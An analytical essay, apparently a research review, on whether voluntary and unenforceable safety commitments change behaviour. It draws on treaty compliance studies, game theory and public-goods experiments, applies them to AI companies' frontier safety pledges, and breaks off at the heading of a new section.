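# Do non-enforceable safety commitments change behaviour, and does enforceability matter?

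## What makes a commitment enforceable

A safety commitment is a stated undertaking to do or not do something in order to prevent harm. A legislature can impose one, or a company or government can make a voluntary commitment that no law requires. In either case, often nobody has the power to make the party keep the commitment. Lawyers, economists and political scientists have long argued over whether unenforceable commitments change behaviour, mostly in work on treaties, industry pledges and public agencies.

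In May 2024 the UK government announced that 16 AI companies, including OpenAI and xAI, had promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. The wording, which appears in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), leaves each company to assess for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough. If a company released a model that crossed its own threshold, the promise by itself would give no court the power to stop the release and no regulator the power to fine the company. The promise might still influence the company, but it is hard to tell whether it does, partly because people use words like "enforceable", "mandatory" and "effective" as if they meant roughly the same thing.

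### Four requirements

A commitment has effective enforcement when there is a realistic prospect that someone will detect a breach and someone with legal power will then impose a remedy or penalty. This requires a duty specific enough to breach, a way to detect breaches, a person or body with legal authority to act on them, and a remedy that leaves the violator worse off. A commitment can lack any one of these while having the other three. Treaties are good examples because states have written them at every level of strength.

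A commitment is harder to enforce when its wording is vague. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer binds its parties under international law, but *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) points out that most of its substantive commitments are worded in general terms, or even as encouragement. A government could therefore do very little about ozone and still argue that it had kept its word. The European Economic Community's original competition rules were also imprecise, but over time court rulings and regulations turned them into a detailed body of law. Vague wording does the most damage when nobody has the authority to interpret it.

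Whaling quotas set clear numerical limits, but detection of violations failed. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, cites evidence that the Soviet Union may have substantially exceeded its quotas, and that it systematically falsified its catch data to hide this. AI companies' promises have a similar weakness. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes self-reporting, with no external verification, as the only accountability mechanism behind them.

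The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar treaty on trade barriers, lacked legal authority. A panel could hear a complaint and find against a country, but either party to the dispute could veto the panel's report, so a ruling stood only if the losing government accepted it. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) reports that GATT members used sanctions once in the agreement's history.

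The same article gives an example of a missing remedy. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of warships between the world wars, and Japan broke it repeatedly. The United States missed most of the violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to the ones its officials knew about or suspected.

According to Downs and colleagues, a punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the violator could gain from the breach, but it need not match the harm done to others. By that test, a $1 million fine can deter a breach worth $500,000 to the violator but not one worth $10 million, even if the larger breach harms nobody. The fine must be larger if the violator expects to escape detection half the time.

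### Who imposed the duty, and how well anyone enforces it

Commitments also differ in whether the party itself or a legislature imposed them. Either kind can have any degree of enforcement.

Two of the four combinations are familiar. When Congress caps emissions of a pollutant, it imposes a duty in unambiguous terms, and agencies and courts apply it. Abbott and colleagues treat such a statute as the prototype of hard law. The AI companies' promise is the opposite case, because the companies wrote their own duty and nobody enforces it.

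In some mixed cases, a legislature sets a goal but nothing enforces it. In the Clean Water Act, Congress set 1985 as the date by which all water pollution should end. Raustiala mentions this as an example of an environmental standard that nobody met and perhaps nobody could. The clause states a national goal but sets no limit for any particular polluter, so there was nobody to penalise when the date passed.

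Ordinary contracts, by contrast, are voluntary but enforceable. No law makes a supplier sign one, but a court will award damages if the supplier does not deliver. The World Trade Organization, which took over from the GATT system, is also voluntary but enforceable. States chose to join it and negotiated its rules, but panel reports and permission to retaliate now take effect automatically unless the members unanimously reject them. Enforcement became much stronger in the change from GATT to the WTO, while the duties remained ones that states had accepted voluntarily, so the two scales are independent.

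Commitments can fall anywhere along both scales. Abbott and colleagues divide legal arrangements by obligation (whether the parties are legally bound), precision, and delegation (whether third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rules), and they argue that each can vary independently. Rating each as high or low gives eight combinations, and they find real institutions for all eight. They deliberately exclude compliance from their definition of legalisation. If "legalised" or "enforceable" meant "obeyed", it would be impossible to ask whether legalisation or enforceability leads to obedience.

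Arguments that compare "voluntary" with "mandatory" rules tend to confuse where a duty came from with whether it is enforced. Both words describe the duty's origin, but people take "voluntary" to mean unenforced and "mandatory" to mean backed by inspections and fines. If a statute works better than an industry pledge, firms may be taking a legislature's word more seriously than their own, or they may be responding to the inspections. A comparison that changes both origin and enforcement cannot separate these explanations. Copying a pledge into law without funding enforcement would help if the first is right, but would be close to useless if the second is. This question matters for laws such as California's SB 53, which turns parts of what AI companies had promised into statutory duties.

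Who imposed a duty matters for at least one reason unrelated to penalties, which is that a party can usually rewrite a commitment it wrote itself. For example, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development. A company subject to a statute can lobby for its repeal but cannot repeal it.

### Compliance and effect

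Compliance means conduct that matches the commitment. Effect means the difference between what a party did and what it would have done without the commitment. Either can occur without the other, as when a party complies fully with a commitment to do what it would have done anyway.

A safety pledge with a lower compliance rate can change the behaviour of more firms. If ten firms sign a pledge and nine comply, but seven of those nine would have done the same without it, compliance is 90% and the pledge has changed the behaviour of two firms. If the same ten firms sign a much harder pledge, which four meet and none would have met otherwise, it has changed the behaviour of four firms, even though compliance is only 40% and critics call the pledge a failure.

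Raustiala gives real examples of rules that were followed but changed little, and of rules that were broken but probably still had an effect. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly the number of whales the industry wanted to catch anyway, so recorded compliance was nearly perfect (the Soviet figures aside) and the quotas changed almost nothing. Los Angeles has violated federal limits on ozone pollution for decades, but the number of days a year on which it exceeded them fell from as many as 180 in the late 1980s to an estimated figure of under 60 by 1999. The city was still out of compliance, but the Clean Air Act probably contributed to the improvement, though other causes may have too.

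The best-known version of this argument comes from Downs and colleagues, who were answering scholars they called the managerial school. Those scholars had observed that states mostly comply with their treaties, that enforcement plays little part in this, and that the remaining failures come from ambiguous texts, weak administrations and economic shocks. They concluded that treaties need better management more than they need penalties. Downs and colleagues agreed with these observations but not with the conclusion. They argued that most treaties require only modest departures from what states would have done anyway. Because states gain little by cheating, these treaties need little enforcement.

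They illustrate the mistake with a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and in a district that made no cuts. She hears about the same number of wrong notes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but she has missed that her orchestras switched to easier pieces. Governments similarly choose which treaties to make, and few will spend years negotiating one they expect to violate.

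The board member needed a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues propose "depth of cooperation", meaning how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They connect depth with enforcement using a simple model in which two countries with 100% tariffs agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other punishes it by abandoning the deal for some number of periods. As the agreed cut grows, both sides benefit more from the treaty, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. In their worked example, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37%. These numbers depend on assumptions chosen for illustration, so the important result is the general pattern that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

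The historical record partly fits the theory. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and the second agreement allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%, so neither required much. In trade and European integration, governments strengthened enforcement as their commitments deepened. But the arms treaties from the end of the Cold War made large cuts without enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues admit these as possible counterexamples, then suggest that the collapse of the Soviet system explains the cuts better than the treaties do. That may well be right, but a similar reply could explain away almost any counterexample. They also concede that their argument "fizzles" if governments rarely face a real temptation to cheat in the areas that matter.

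Their argument establishes that a high compliance rate is no evidence that unenforced promises changed behaviour, though they may still have done so.

### Self-selection

Suppose ten other firms declined to sign the easier pledge, and three of them behaved well anyway. Then 90% of signers behaved well, compared with 30% of non-signers, a gap of six firms. The pledge accounts for two of the six. The other four are due to self-selection, because firms that already behave well are more likely to sign. This makes almost any voluntary commitment look more effective than it is.

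Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares measuring a treaty's effect on the countries that sign it to testing a drug by letting people decide for themselves whether to take it. Only sick people take the drug, so its effect can't be separated from the differences between the people who took it and those who didn't. She studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which a country promises not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. The IMF neither rewards countries for signing nor punishes them for staying out. An earlier study by the political scientist Beth Simmons had found that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. But Von Stein found that among countries that would later sign, the share with restrictions dropped from 70% to 31% about four years before signing. The IMF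 was encouraging countries to sign once they had already cut their restrictions.

Researchers can adjust for measurable traits, such as a country's income or trade. They cannot directly measure how much a government cares about open markets or its standing with the IMF, and those attitudes probably affect both whether it signs and how it behaves afterwards. Von Stein built a statistical model to allow for such hidden factors. The estimated effect fell to about 13 points, and she concluded that the commitment itself did little to constrain governments.

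Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. A government that signs in good faith may later be tempted to break its word, and having signed may hold it back. They also argued that early reform can be an effect of the treaty, if a government changes its policies because it plans to sign and does not want to be found in breach. They found that most of the drop from 27 to 13 points came from other changes von Stein had made, such as how her model handled the passage of time. With everything else in that model held fixed, correcting for self-selection lowered the estimate only from 16.4 points to 12.9 for countries one year past their last restriction. Their own analysis used matching, which pairs each signatory with a non-signatory that looked similar beforehand, and found effects close to the original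 ones.

Matching also has a limit, because two countries can be alike on the measured variables and still differ in the attitudes von Stein was worried about. Neither side had the data to settle whether they did. The estimate seems to change a good deal with modelling choices on which reasonable people differ, which is a reason to distrust any single figure for the effect of a voluntary commitment.

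A convincing study needs a credible estimate of what the signatories would have done without signing. Random assignment provides the best one, because chance decides who makes the commitment. Without it, researchers can sometimes use a natural experiment, in which a rule changes in one place and stays the same elsewhere. Raustiala describes one from the 1990s, when Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive reasonably. The share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% in the first few months. However, most of the fast drivers came from other states, and some may have come because the limit had gone, so self-selection may have affected this result too.

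Where neither is available, researchers need records that start early enough to capture changes parties made in preparation for signing, and data that the signatories did not report about themselves. Researchers studying AI companies face the same difficulty. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that companies with high scores tended to be early signatories, which could be because the pledge changed their behaviour or because careful companies signed first.

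## Why a duty without a penalty might still be kept

A commitment has no effect unless it changes something its maker cares about. A penalty can do this, but a company that breaks its word can also lose customers, staff or the cooperation of its rivals. Economists and legal theorists have worked out when such losses are large enough to keep a party to its word.

### A decision rule

Suppose an AI company has promised to run a set of safety tests before each release. To a first approximation, it will keep the promise if

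c ≤ d(eF + R) + m

Here c is the cost of keeping the commitment, d is the chance that someone detects a breach, and e is the chance that a regulator or court penalises a detected breach. F is the penalty, and R is the loss of reputation that follows detection. m is the harm inside the company from breaking the promise, such as staff who resign or managers who feel guilty. The company bears m even if no outsider finds out.

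Some invented figures show how the terms interact. The tests cost $10 million. If the company skips them, outsiders have a 20% chance of noticing, and the regulator fines half of the breaches that come to light. The fine is $1 million, the bad publicity from a discovered breach costs $30 million, and the internal cost is $2 million whether or not anyone notices. Breaking the promise then has an expected cost of 0.2 × (0.5 × 1 + 30) + 2, or $8.1 million. That is less than the $10 million the company saves, so it skips the tests.

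Raising the fine to $20 million brings the expected cost of skipping the tests to $10 million, which only makes the company indifferent between running them and skipping them. If the fine stays at $1 million but the chance of detection rises to 30%, the expected cost is $11.15 million and the company runs the tests. It would run them even if the legislature then abolished the fine, because the other expected costs still total $11 million.

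The fine does so little because the company pays it only if someone notices the breach and the regulator then acts, which happens one time in ten. Each extra million dollars of fine adds $100,000 to the expected cost, while each extra percentage point of detection adds $305,000. But this depends on R being $30 million. If customers and recruits did not care whether the company ran the tests, R would be zero, and with detection at 20% the fine would have to reach $80 million.

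The rule comes from the economic theory of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) made the number of offences depend on the chance of conviction, the size of the punishment, and a catch-all variable for everything else, including a person's willingness to break the law. He noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In his model this is true only if offenders like taking risks, because doubling the chance of a fine raises the expected loss as much as doubling the fine. Reputation is another explanation, because detection brings bad publicity as well as the fine. Even a company that doesn't like taking risks would therefore respond more to a doubled chance of detection than to a doubled fine.

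R also depends on what other firms do. In *Laws and Norms*, Bénabou and Tirole (2025) use a similar rule, in which people weigh what they give up by behaving well against incentives, their own motives and what others will think of them. A breach marks someone as one of the worst when nearly everyone complies, and complying earns admiration when hardly anyone does. When about half comply, observers learn little from either choice, so reputation has the least influence. This holds if most people have middling motives and few have extreme ones, which may not describe an industry with a handful of leading firms. If it does, penalties are most needed for safety practices that about half the industry follows.

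Reputation can also take a long time to recover. Bénabou and Tirole cite work by Besley, Jensen and Persson on local taxes in Britain, where evasion rose from about 3% to about 15% after the government brought in an unpopular poll tax in 1990. The government dropped the tax after three years, but evasion stayed above its old level until at least 2009.

### When rivals gain from a breach

The rule leaves out rivals, but part of the cost of keeping a safety commitment is the business that a less careful rival might take. Suppose the company and a rival have made the same promise, and their payoffs (the company's first) are as follows.

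| | Rival keeps | Rival breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm breaks | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival keeps its promise, the firm gets 4 by breaking its own and 3 by keeping it. If the rival breaks its promise, the firm gets 2 by breaking and 1 by keeping. Breaking is better either way, so both firms break and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both kept their promises. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety scenarios built from game theory, uses it to represent races to develop more capable systems.

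Breaking the commitment gains the firm 1 whatever the rival does, so any expected penalty above 1 makes keeping it the better choice. At the earlier odds of one fine per ten breaches, the fine would have to exceed 10.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without external enforcement. That is right if the firms play this game once, but companies that release models every few months play it repeatedly. Suppose each firm keeps its promise until the other breaks theirs, and then breaks its own in every later round. The first firm to break its promise gains 1 in that round (4 instead of 3) but loses 1 in every round afterwards (2 instead of 3).

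Whether breaking the promise is worth it depends on how much the firm values the future. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. The later losses are then worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ). This is at least 1 when δ is at least 1/2, so firms that are patient enough can keep their promises without a regulator. A firm that expects to go bankrupt, or thinks that whoever wins the next round will win everything, has a low δ and is harder to restrain.

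A rival can also retaliate only after it notices the breach. If a breach stays hidden for two rounds instead of one, the cheater collects the extra payoff twice before the punishment starts, and the discount factor needed to deter cheating rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion in a model closer to the AI industry. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits permanently. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing cannot last because it endangers each firm's own future profits, so the firms hold back without government intervention. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last. Restraint is harder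 to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

The firms in this model care about disaster only because it would end their profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, restraint would be easier to sustain, but a profit-maximising firm may not count it.

Firms may not want mutual restraint. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose the safe option can expect 59 points each. Two who always choose the unsafe option can expect 68 points each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a disaster that wipes out their winnings. Mutual safety therefore gives them a higher expected score only if the chance of disaster is above about 13%. Below that, the players have no shared interest in a pledge, and if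 unsafe development would harm the public, only outside pressure is likely to protect it.

### When an announcement is enough

If the table instead gave 2.5 rather than 4 to a firm that breaks its commitment while its rival keeps, each firm would do better by matching its rival. Keeping would be better if the rival keeps (3 against 2.5), and breaking would still be better if the rival breaks (2 against 1). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. *GT-HarmBench* uses it to represent the adoption of safe practices. A shared format for reporting accidents might fit, if it becomes more useful as more firms adopt it.

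With the payoffs in this game, the firm should keep the commitment if it thinks the rival is at least two-thirds likely to do so. An announcement that raised this estimate from a half to three-quarters would change the firm's behaviour without changing the payoffs.

McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, argues that law often changes behaviour without the threat of a penalty, by shaping what people expect one another to do. If a country has no convention about which side of the road to drive on, the government can create one by announcing "drive on the right". Drivers will obey without the threat of a fine, because each expects the others to drive on the right and wants to avoid a crash. The announcement creates a focal point, meaning an option that stands out enough for people to expect one another to choose it. Private bodies can create focal points too, so an industry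 pledge could coordinate behaviour as a statute does, although McAdams thinks law has advantages in publicity and in offering a single answer.

McAdams gives the example of medieval Iceland, which for several hundred years had courts but no police or sheriffs to carry out their judgments. The winner's relatives had to enforce a judgment themselves, by violence if necessary. McAdams suggests that a ruling led both sides to expect the winner to fight and the loser to back down, so the loser often had reason to give way even if he thought the court was wrong. A safety duty without a legal penalty might work similarly if customers or business partners treated a breach as a reason to stop doing business with the company.

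In some conflicts, two people want different outcomes but both want to avoid a fight. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, used a game of this kind and found that a message highlighting one outcome tended to produce it, even when a random mechanical process had selected the message.

But an announcement can't do much in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because each firm does better by breaking its commitment even if it is certain the other will keep theirs. McAdams accepts that sanctions may be necessary in that case. If the game is repeated and the firms are patient enough, keeping and breaking the commitment can both be stable, and an announcement may help the firms settle on the better outcome. The same is true in the middle range of risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

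Announcements can also fail in a stag hunt if a firm loses too much by being the only one to comply. If a firm that complies alone loses 3 instead of gaining 1, it needs to be about 91% sure that its rival will comply before it does so itself. Firms may also differ in what they stand to gain. Even if most would comply as long as the others did, one might still gain more by breaking the commitment, and that firm may need the threat of a penalty.

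*Compliance on the Cheap*, a New Rambler Review article about McAdams's later work on the subject, raises a further objection. Stop signs are much the same around the world, yet most drivers in the reviewer's hometown in India treat them as optional. McAdams could reply that drivers there expect others to ignore the signs. That is probably true, but then something besides the sign determines whether people expect obedience, and his theory does not fully explain what.

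### Procedures, the threat of regulation and respect for law

A commitment may also last because a company has organised itself around it. Suppose $6 million of the $10 million for safety tests goes on hiring a team, buying equipment and making the team's approval a step in the release process. Once the company has spent that money, skipping the tests saves only $4 million, which is less than the $8.1 million expected cost of a breach. The company needed some other reason to start testing, perhaps an enthusiastic chief executive or a demanding customer, but the tests can continue after that reason is gone. The testing team would also notice a breach and might resign or complain over it, which raises both d and m.

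*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) makes a similar assumption in its theory of why firms voluntarily cut pollution. It assumes that a firm can't easily reverse its cuts, for instance because it has built them into its production technology or has sold an environmental group the right to dictate how it logs a forest. This mechanism works best for routine duties. It works less well for a promise to withhold a dangerous model, because most of the cost comes when the model is finished and the company has to give up the revenue, and earlier spending on testing doesn't reduce that cost.

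Maxwell and colleagues focused mainly on the threat of regulation. In their model, firms first decide how much pollution to cut, and consumers then decide whether to pay to organise and lobby for stricter rules. If organising is very expensive, consumers will stay out whatever the firms do, so the firms have no reason to act. If it is very cheap, keeping consumers out may take more cuts than the firms are willing to make. Between these extremes, firms can cut just enough pollution that lobbying is no longer worthwhile for consumers. The data fit this account, since toxic releases were lower in American states where membership of conservation groups was higher.

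In the running example, suppose a new law would cost the company $25 million. If keeping its promise makes the law ten percentage points less likely, the company gains another $2.5 million by keeping it. The total gain is then $10.6 million, which is enough for the company to run the tests. If keeping the promise makes the law only five points less likely, the total is $9.35 million and the company doesn't run them. A law would apply to the whole industry, so each firm would like the others to do the work of preventing it. Maxwell and colleagues find that firms can forestall regulation in more circumstances when they coordinate.

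This motive disappears if a government convincingly rules out regulation. It can also discourage firms from doing too much voluntarily. Lyon and Maxwell (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, point out that a regulator may demand more from firms that have already shown they can do more. If the law passes anyway, a company that voluntarily ran expensive tests may face a stricter standard than its rivals.

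Some people also obey the law because it is the law. McAdams and Nadler treat belief in the law's legitimacy as a reason for compliance separate from sanctions and coordination, and Becker included law-abidingness in his catch-all variable. Such a belief raises m in the decision rule. If turning the testing promise into a statute raised m from $2 million to $4 million, the company would comply at $10.1 million with the same fine and chance of detection. A company has no conscience, so the effect depends on directors, lawyers and engineers who are unwilling to break the law. They may feel less bound by a vague statute, or by one they think nobody takes seriously.

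People can also learn from a statute how serious a problem is. Bénabou and Tirole consider a government that knows more than the public about the harm an activity causes. If people care about the consequences of their actions, they may infer from a tough law that the harm is large, which gives them a stronger reason of their own to comply.

### When a penalty or a pledge makes things worse

A tough law can also weaken the stigma of cheating. If people think the government knows how others behave, they may take a heavy penalty as a sign that many of them cheat. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that a government should set softer penalties than it otherwise would when the law mainly reveals how willing people are to comply, and tougher ones when it mainly reveals how much harm they do. This applies when penalties or rewards are costly to use. If they cost nothing, the government can set them at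 the right level without worrying about what people infer from them.

A penalty may also make people feel that they can pay to break a duty. Gneezy and Rustichini reported in *A Fine Is a Price* that more parents collected their children late after day-care centres introduced a fine for lateness, and that lateness did not fall when the centres removed the fine. But when Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues surveyed people about a similar situation in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, fines reduced the lateness that respondents expected.

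If the effect is real, small fines are the most likely to cause it. In the running example, breaking the promise costs the company $8 million when there is no fine, and a $1 million fine adds only $0.1 million. If managers come to see the fine as the price of skipping the tests, and m falls from $2 million to $1.5 million, the total drops to $7.6 million, so the company has less reason to comply than it had with no fine. A fine large enough to deter by itself would not have this problem.

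A pledge can do harm by taking the place of something stronger. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments in which modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in an industry joined. Maxwell and colleagues cite a report that Union Carbide, a chemical company, used its industry's voluntary programme as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices. In their model, though, consumers gain when firms forestall regulation, because consumers get some pollution cuts without paying for a political fight. That result depends on firms making the cuts before the public decides whether to lobby. If a promise alone calms the public, a firm can avoid regulation and then break the promise.

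### Where enforcement should matter most

Downs and colleagues argued that enforcement matters more when a treaty demands more, and the same should be true of safety commitments. Reputation and the internal difficulty of breaking a commitment may be enough to make a firm keep one that demands little, but not one that demands a lot.

Enforcement should also matter more where outsiders can't easily see a breach, since a hidden breach doesn't hurt a company's reputation. But enforcement then has to include inspections or some other way to detect breaches. It should also matter more where firms can take business from rivals by cheating than where each firm prefers to do what the others do.

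These predictions are hard to test because nobody can measure R or m precisely. Someone who already knows what a company did can usually find values that explain it. A fair test needs cases that differ in cost, visibility or rivalry but are otherwise alike. If firms kept expensive, hidden commitments as reliably as cheap, visible ones, even when rivals were profiting from breaches, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

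The theory predicts that AI companies will often publish frontier safety frameworks without being forced to, but will be much less reliable about withholding models that fail their tests. In a framework, a developer says which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Publishing one takes few resources, and anyone can see whether it exists. Withholding a valuable model because it failed an internal test is expensive, a competitor can take the customers, and outsiders may never learn about the test.

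## Experiments on rules and pledges without penalties

In a real industry, outsiders cannot observe what a firm loses by breaking a promise, or what it would have done without the promise. Experimenters can avoid both problems by setting the payoffs themselves and randomly assigning people to play a game with or without a rule.

The laboratory experiments below use versions of the public goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma with more players and more than two choices. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common fund that benefits everyone. The group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by contributing less. Contributing stands in for keeping a costly commitment.

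### A fine too small to deter

In *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyran and Feld (2002) tested whether people follow a rule when breaking it would earn them more. They put 102 students at the University of St. Gallen into anonymous groups of three, and each student played each version of the game once. Each student had 20 points, worth about $9, to keep or contribute to a group fund. Every point in the fund paid half a point to each group member, so a student who contributed all 20 points got 10 back, for a net loss of 10.

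For 42 of the students, the experimenters imposed the rules. With no rule, these students contributed 30% of their points on average. Under what Tyran and Feld call severe law, anyone who contributed less than the full 20 points lost 14, and contributions rose to 93%. Under mild law the deduction was only 4 points, so a student still gained 6 points by contributing nothing. Contributions under mild law were 38%, statistically indistinguishable from the 30% with no rule.

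The other 60 students voted on the rules first. In groups where a majority accepted the mild law, students contributed 64%, although the deduction was the same 4 points. In groups that rejected it, they contributed 22%.

Self-selection could explain this gap if cooperative students voted for the mild law and would have contributed anyway. To check, Tyran and Feld grouped the students by their own votes. Contributions depended far more on whether the law passed than on how a student had voted. Students who had voted for the law contributed 62% where it passed and 17% where it failed, while those who had voted against it contributed 68% and 23%.

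This is probably because the vote changed what students expected of one another. Students expected the other two members of their group to contribute about a quarter of their points if neither had voted for the mild law, and about 95% if both had. Those who expected more from others also gave more themselves. The vote seems to have worked like the announcements in McAdams's theory, even though the underlying game was a prisoner's dilemma. The journal version of the study, *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent* (Tyran and Feld, 2006), reports the same main result.

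The experiment doesn't show that the rule was necessary. A vote on a purely symbolic statement might have revealed just as much about the other players. A company's signature on a pledge may also be less informative than a student's vote, because the students voted in secret and had no public image to protect, whereas a company can gain good publicity by signing a pledge it expects to break.

The students made each decision only once, so the experiment also can't show how long the higher contributions would have lasted. Galbiati and Vertova (2008), in *Obligations and cooperative behaviour in public good games*, followed contributions over time. They varied the minimum contribution required by a rule but held constant the financial incentive to contribute a little more. Different minimums produced significantly different average contributions, so the stated obligation affected contributions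 independently of the incentive.

However, contributions declined over time, and the obligation affected only the speed of the decline. Contributions recovered temporarily when the experimenters unexpectedly raised the minimum, but continued to decline as before when they lowered it. If companies behave in the same way, judging a pledge by their conduct in the first year will overstate its lasting effect.

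In a related experiment, Galbiati and Vertova (2007) found that obligations worked partly by changing people's preferences and partly by changing what they expected others to do. The effect on expectations may help explain the decline. A player who contributes because the rule makes her expect others to contribute has less reason to continue once she sees them giving less than she expected.

### Pledging to prevent a shared catastrophe

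Under the Paris climate agreement, each country sets its own emissions target and has its progress reviewed, but nobody can fine a country that misses its target. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested a simplified version of this process in a game played by 195 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of five. The instructions did not mention climate change, and the game fits any group whose members can each pay to reduce a danger they all share. The experiment is the closest laboratory match to safety pledges by competing AI companies.

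Each player started with 20 chips, 5 worth €0.10 each and 15 worth €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the five players. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, a catastrophe was certain and each player lost €20. Each chip above 50 cut the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, until it reached zero at 100. The group had only 25 of the €0.10 chips, so it could not reduce the risk without contributing €1 chips.

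Once a group had passed 50, each further €1 chip was worth €0.45 on average to every player, €0.05 directly and €0.40 from the lower risk of losing €20. That added up to €2.25 across the group, but the player who gave up the chip lost €0.55 on balance. Each player would go home with €24 (including a fixed €19 that could not go into the fund) if everyone contributed everything, and with €14.50 if everyone kept everything.

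The players first proposed a group target, and the median proposal became the target. Each player then pledged a number of chips, and finally contributed in two rounds. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding, and players could see one another's choices after every step. Ten groups played only this version. In the other 29 groups, players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient) and saw each player's average grade. They did this after the pledges, between the two rounds of contributions, or after the last round, and the grades did not affect anyone's pay.

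Barrett (2015), in *Design of a Climate Agreement*, gives the group averages, out of 100 chips. The last column divides contributions by pledges.

| When players graded one another | Target | Pledged | Contributed | Share of pledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 84.0 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 78% |
| After the pledges | 95.2 | 90.0 | 64.2 | 71% |
| Between the two rounds | 88.2 | 83.6 | 63.6 | 76% |
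| After the last round | 96.7 | 91.5 | 69.0 | 75% |

Review, in the form of grades, raised pledges more than contributions. Grading after the pledges added 15 chips to the average group's pledge but only 6 to its contribution. Grading at the end had the largest effect, adding 17 chips to pledges and 11 to contributions. The players had already made their contributions by then, so any effect must have come from expecting the grades.

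The extra 11 chips lowered the average chance of catastrophe from 84% to 62%, which would be a valuable improvement if it were reliable. But Barrett and Dannenberg describe the increase in contributions as only borderline significant (p = 0.112), and the increases from the other two kinds of review were further from significance. Each treatment had only nine or ten groups, and group contributions ranged from 25 to 95 chips with grading at the end, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The evidence that review raised pledges is stronger.

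Groups without review kept the largest share of their pledges because they had promised less, and on average they contributed the least. Judging the groups by compliance alone would therefore make review look harmful.

Barrett and Dannenberg used regressions to trace how the effect of review weakened between the target and the contribution. Players who knew that grading would come after the pledges or at the end proposed group targets about 13 chips higher. For each extra chip in the target, a player pledged about 0.21 more, and for each extra chip pledged, contributed about 0.31 more. A target 13 chips higher therefore led each player to pledge about 2.7 more chips and contribute less than one more. Higher pledges also raised what players expected of the others, and each extra chip expected from the average co-player went with a contribution 0.77 chips higher.

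These figures may overstate the influence of pledges, because the experimenters randomly assigned only the review. A player who already intended to be generous would probably both pledge and contribute more.

Low pledges predicted contributions better than high pledges did. With one exception, players who pledged little also contributed little, but those who pledged a lot sometimes contributed a lot and sometimes very little. If companies behave similarly, a company's refusal to sign a strong safety pledge is a useful warning, but its signature is weak evidence of what it will do.

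The players noticed broken promises. When they graded each other before anyone had contributed, they gave better grades for higher pledges. When they graded at the end, a higher pledge earned a worse grade for the same contribution. They were more lenient with themselves, giving their own conduct an average final grade of 2.4 (lower is better), while their co-players gave it 3.6. This leniency is a reason to be cautious about commitments that let each company judge its own compliance.

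A few free riders could spoil the result for a whole group. Of the 39 groups, 11 contributed at least 75 chips, and 6 contributed 50 or fewer, which made the catastrophe certain. Barrett and Dannenberg counted anyone who gave five chips or fewer in the first round as a free rider. The 11 successful groups had one free rider in total, while the 6 failures averaged 1.66 each. Players who had been willing to cooperate saw the free riding and cut their own contributions in the second round. In an industry with a handful of leading developers, one or two firms that ignored a pledge might similarly lead the rest to abandon it.

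Players in all four treatments made pledges, so the experiment tests the effect of reviewing pledges but not the effect of making them. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review reduced cooperation, but they note that other non-binding arrangements have reduced it by giving players another reason to be frustrated. Their game was also a favourable setting in some respects, because everyone could see exactly what everyone else had contributed and all the pledges used the same unit. Safety promises such as "adequate testing" have no common unit, and much of the conduct they cover takes place inside the company.

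### A church tax without enforcement

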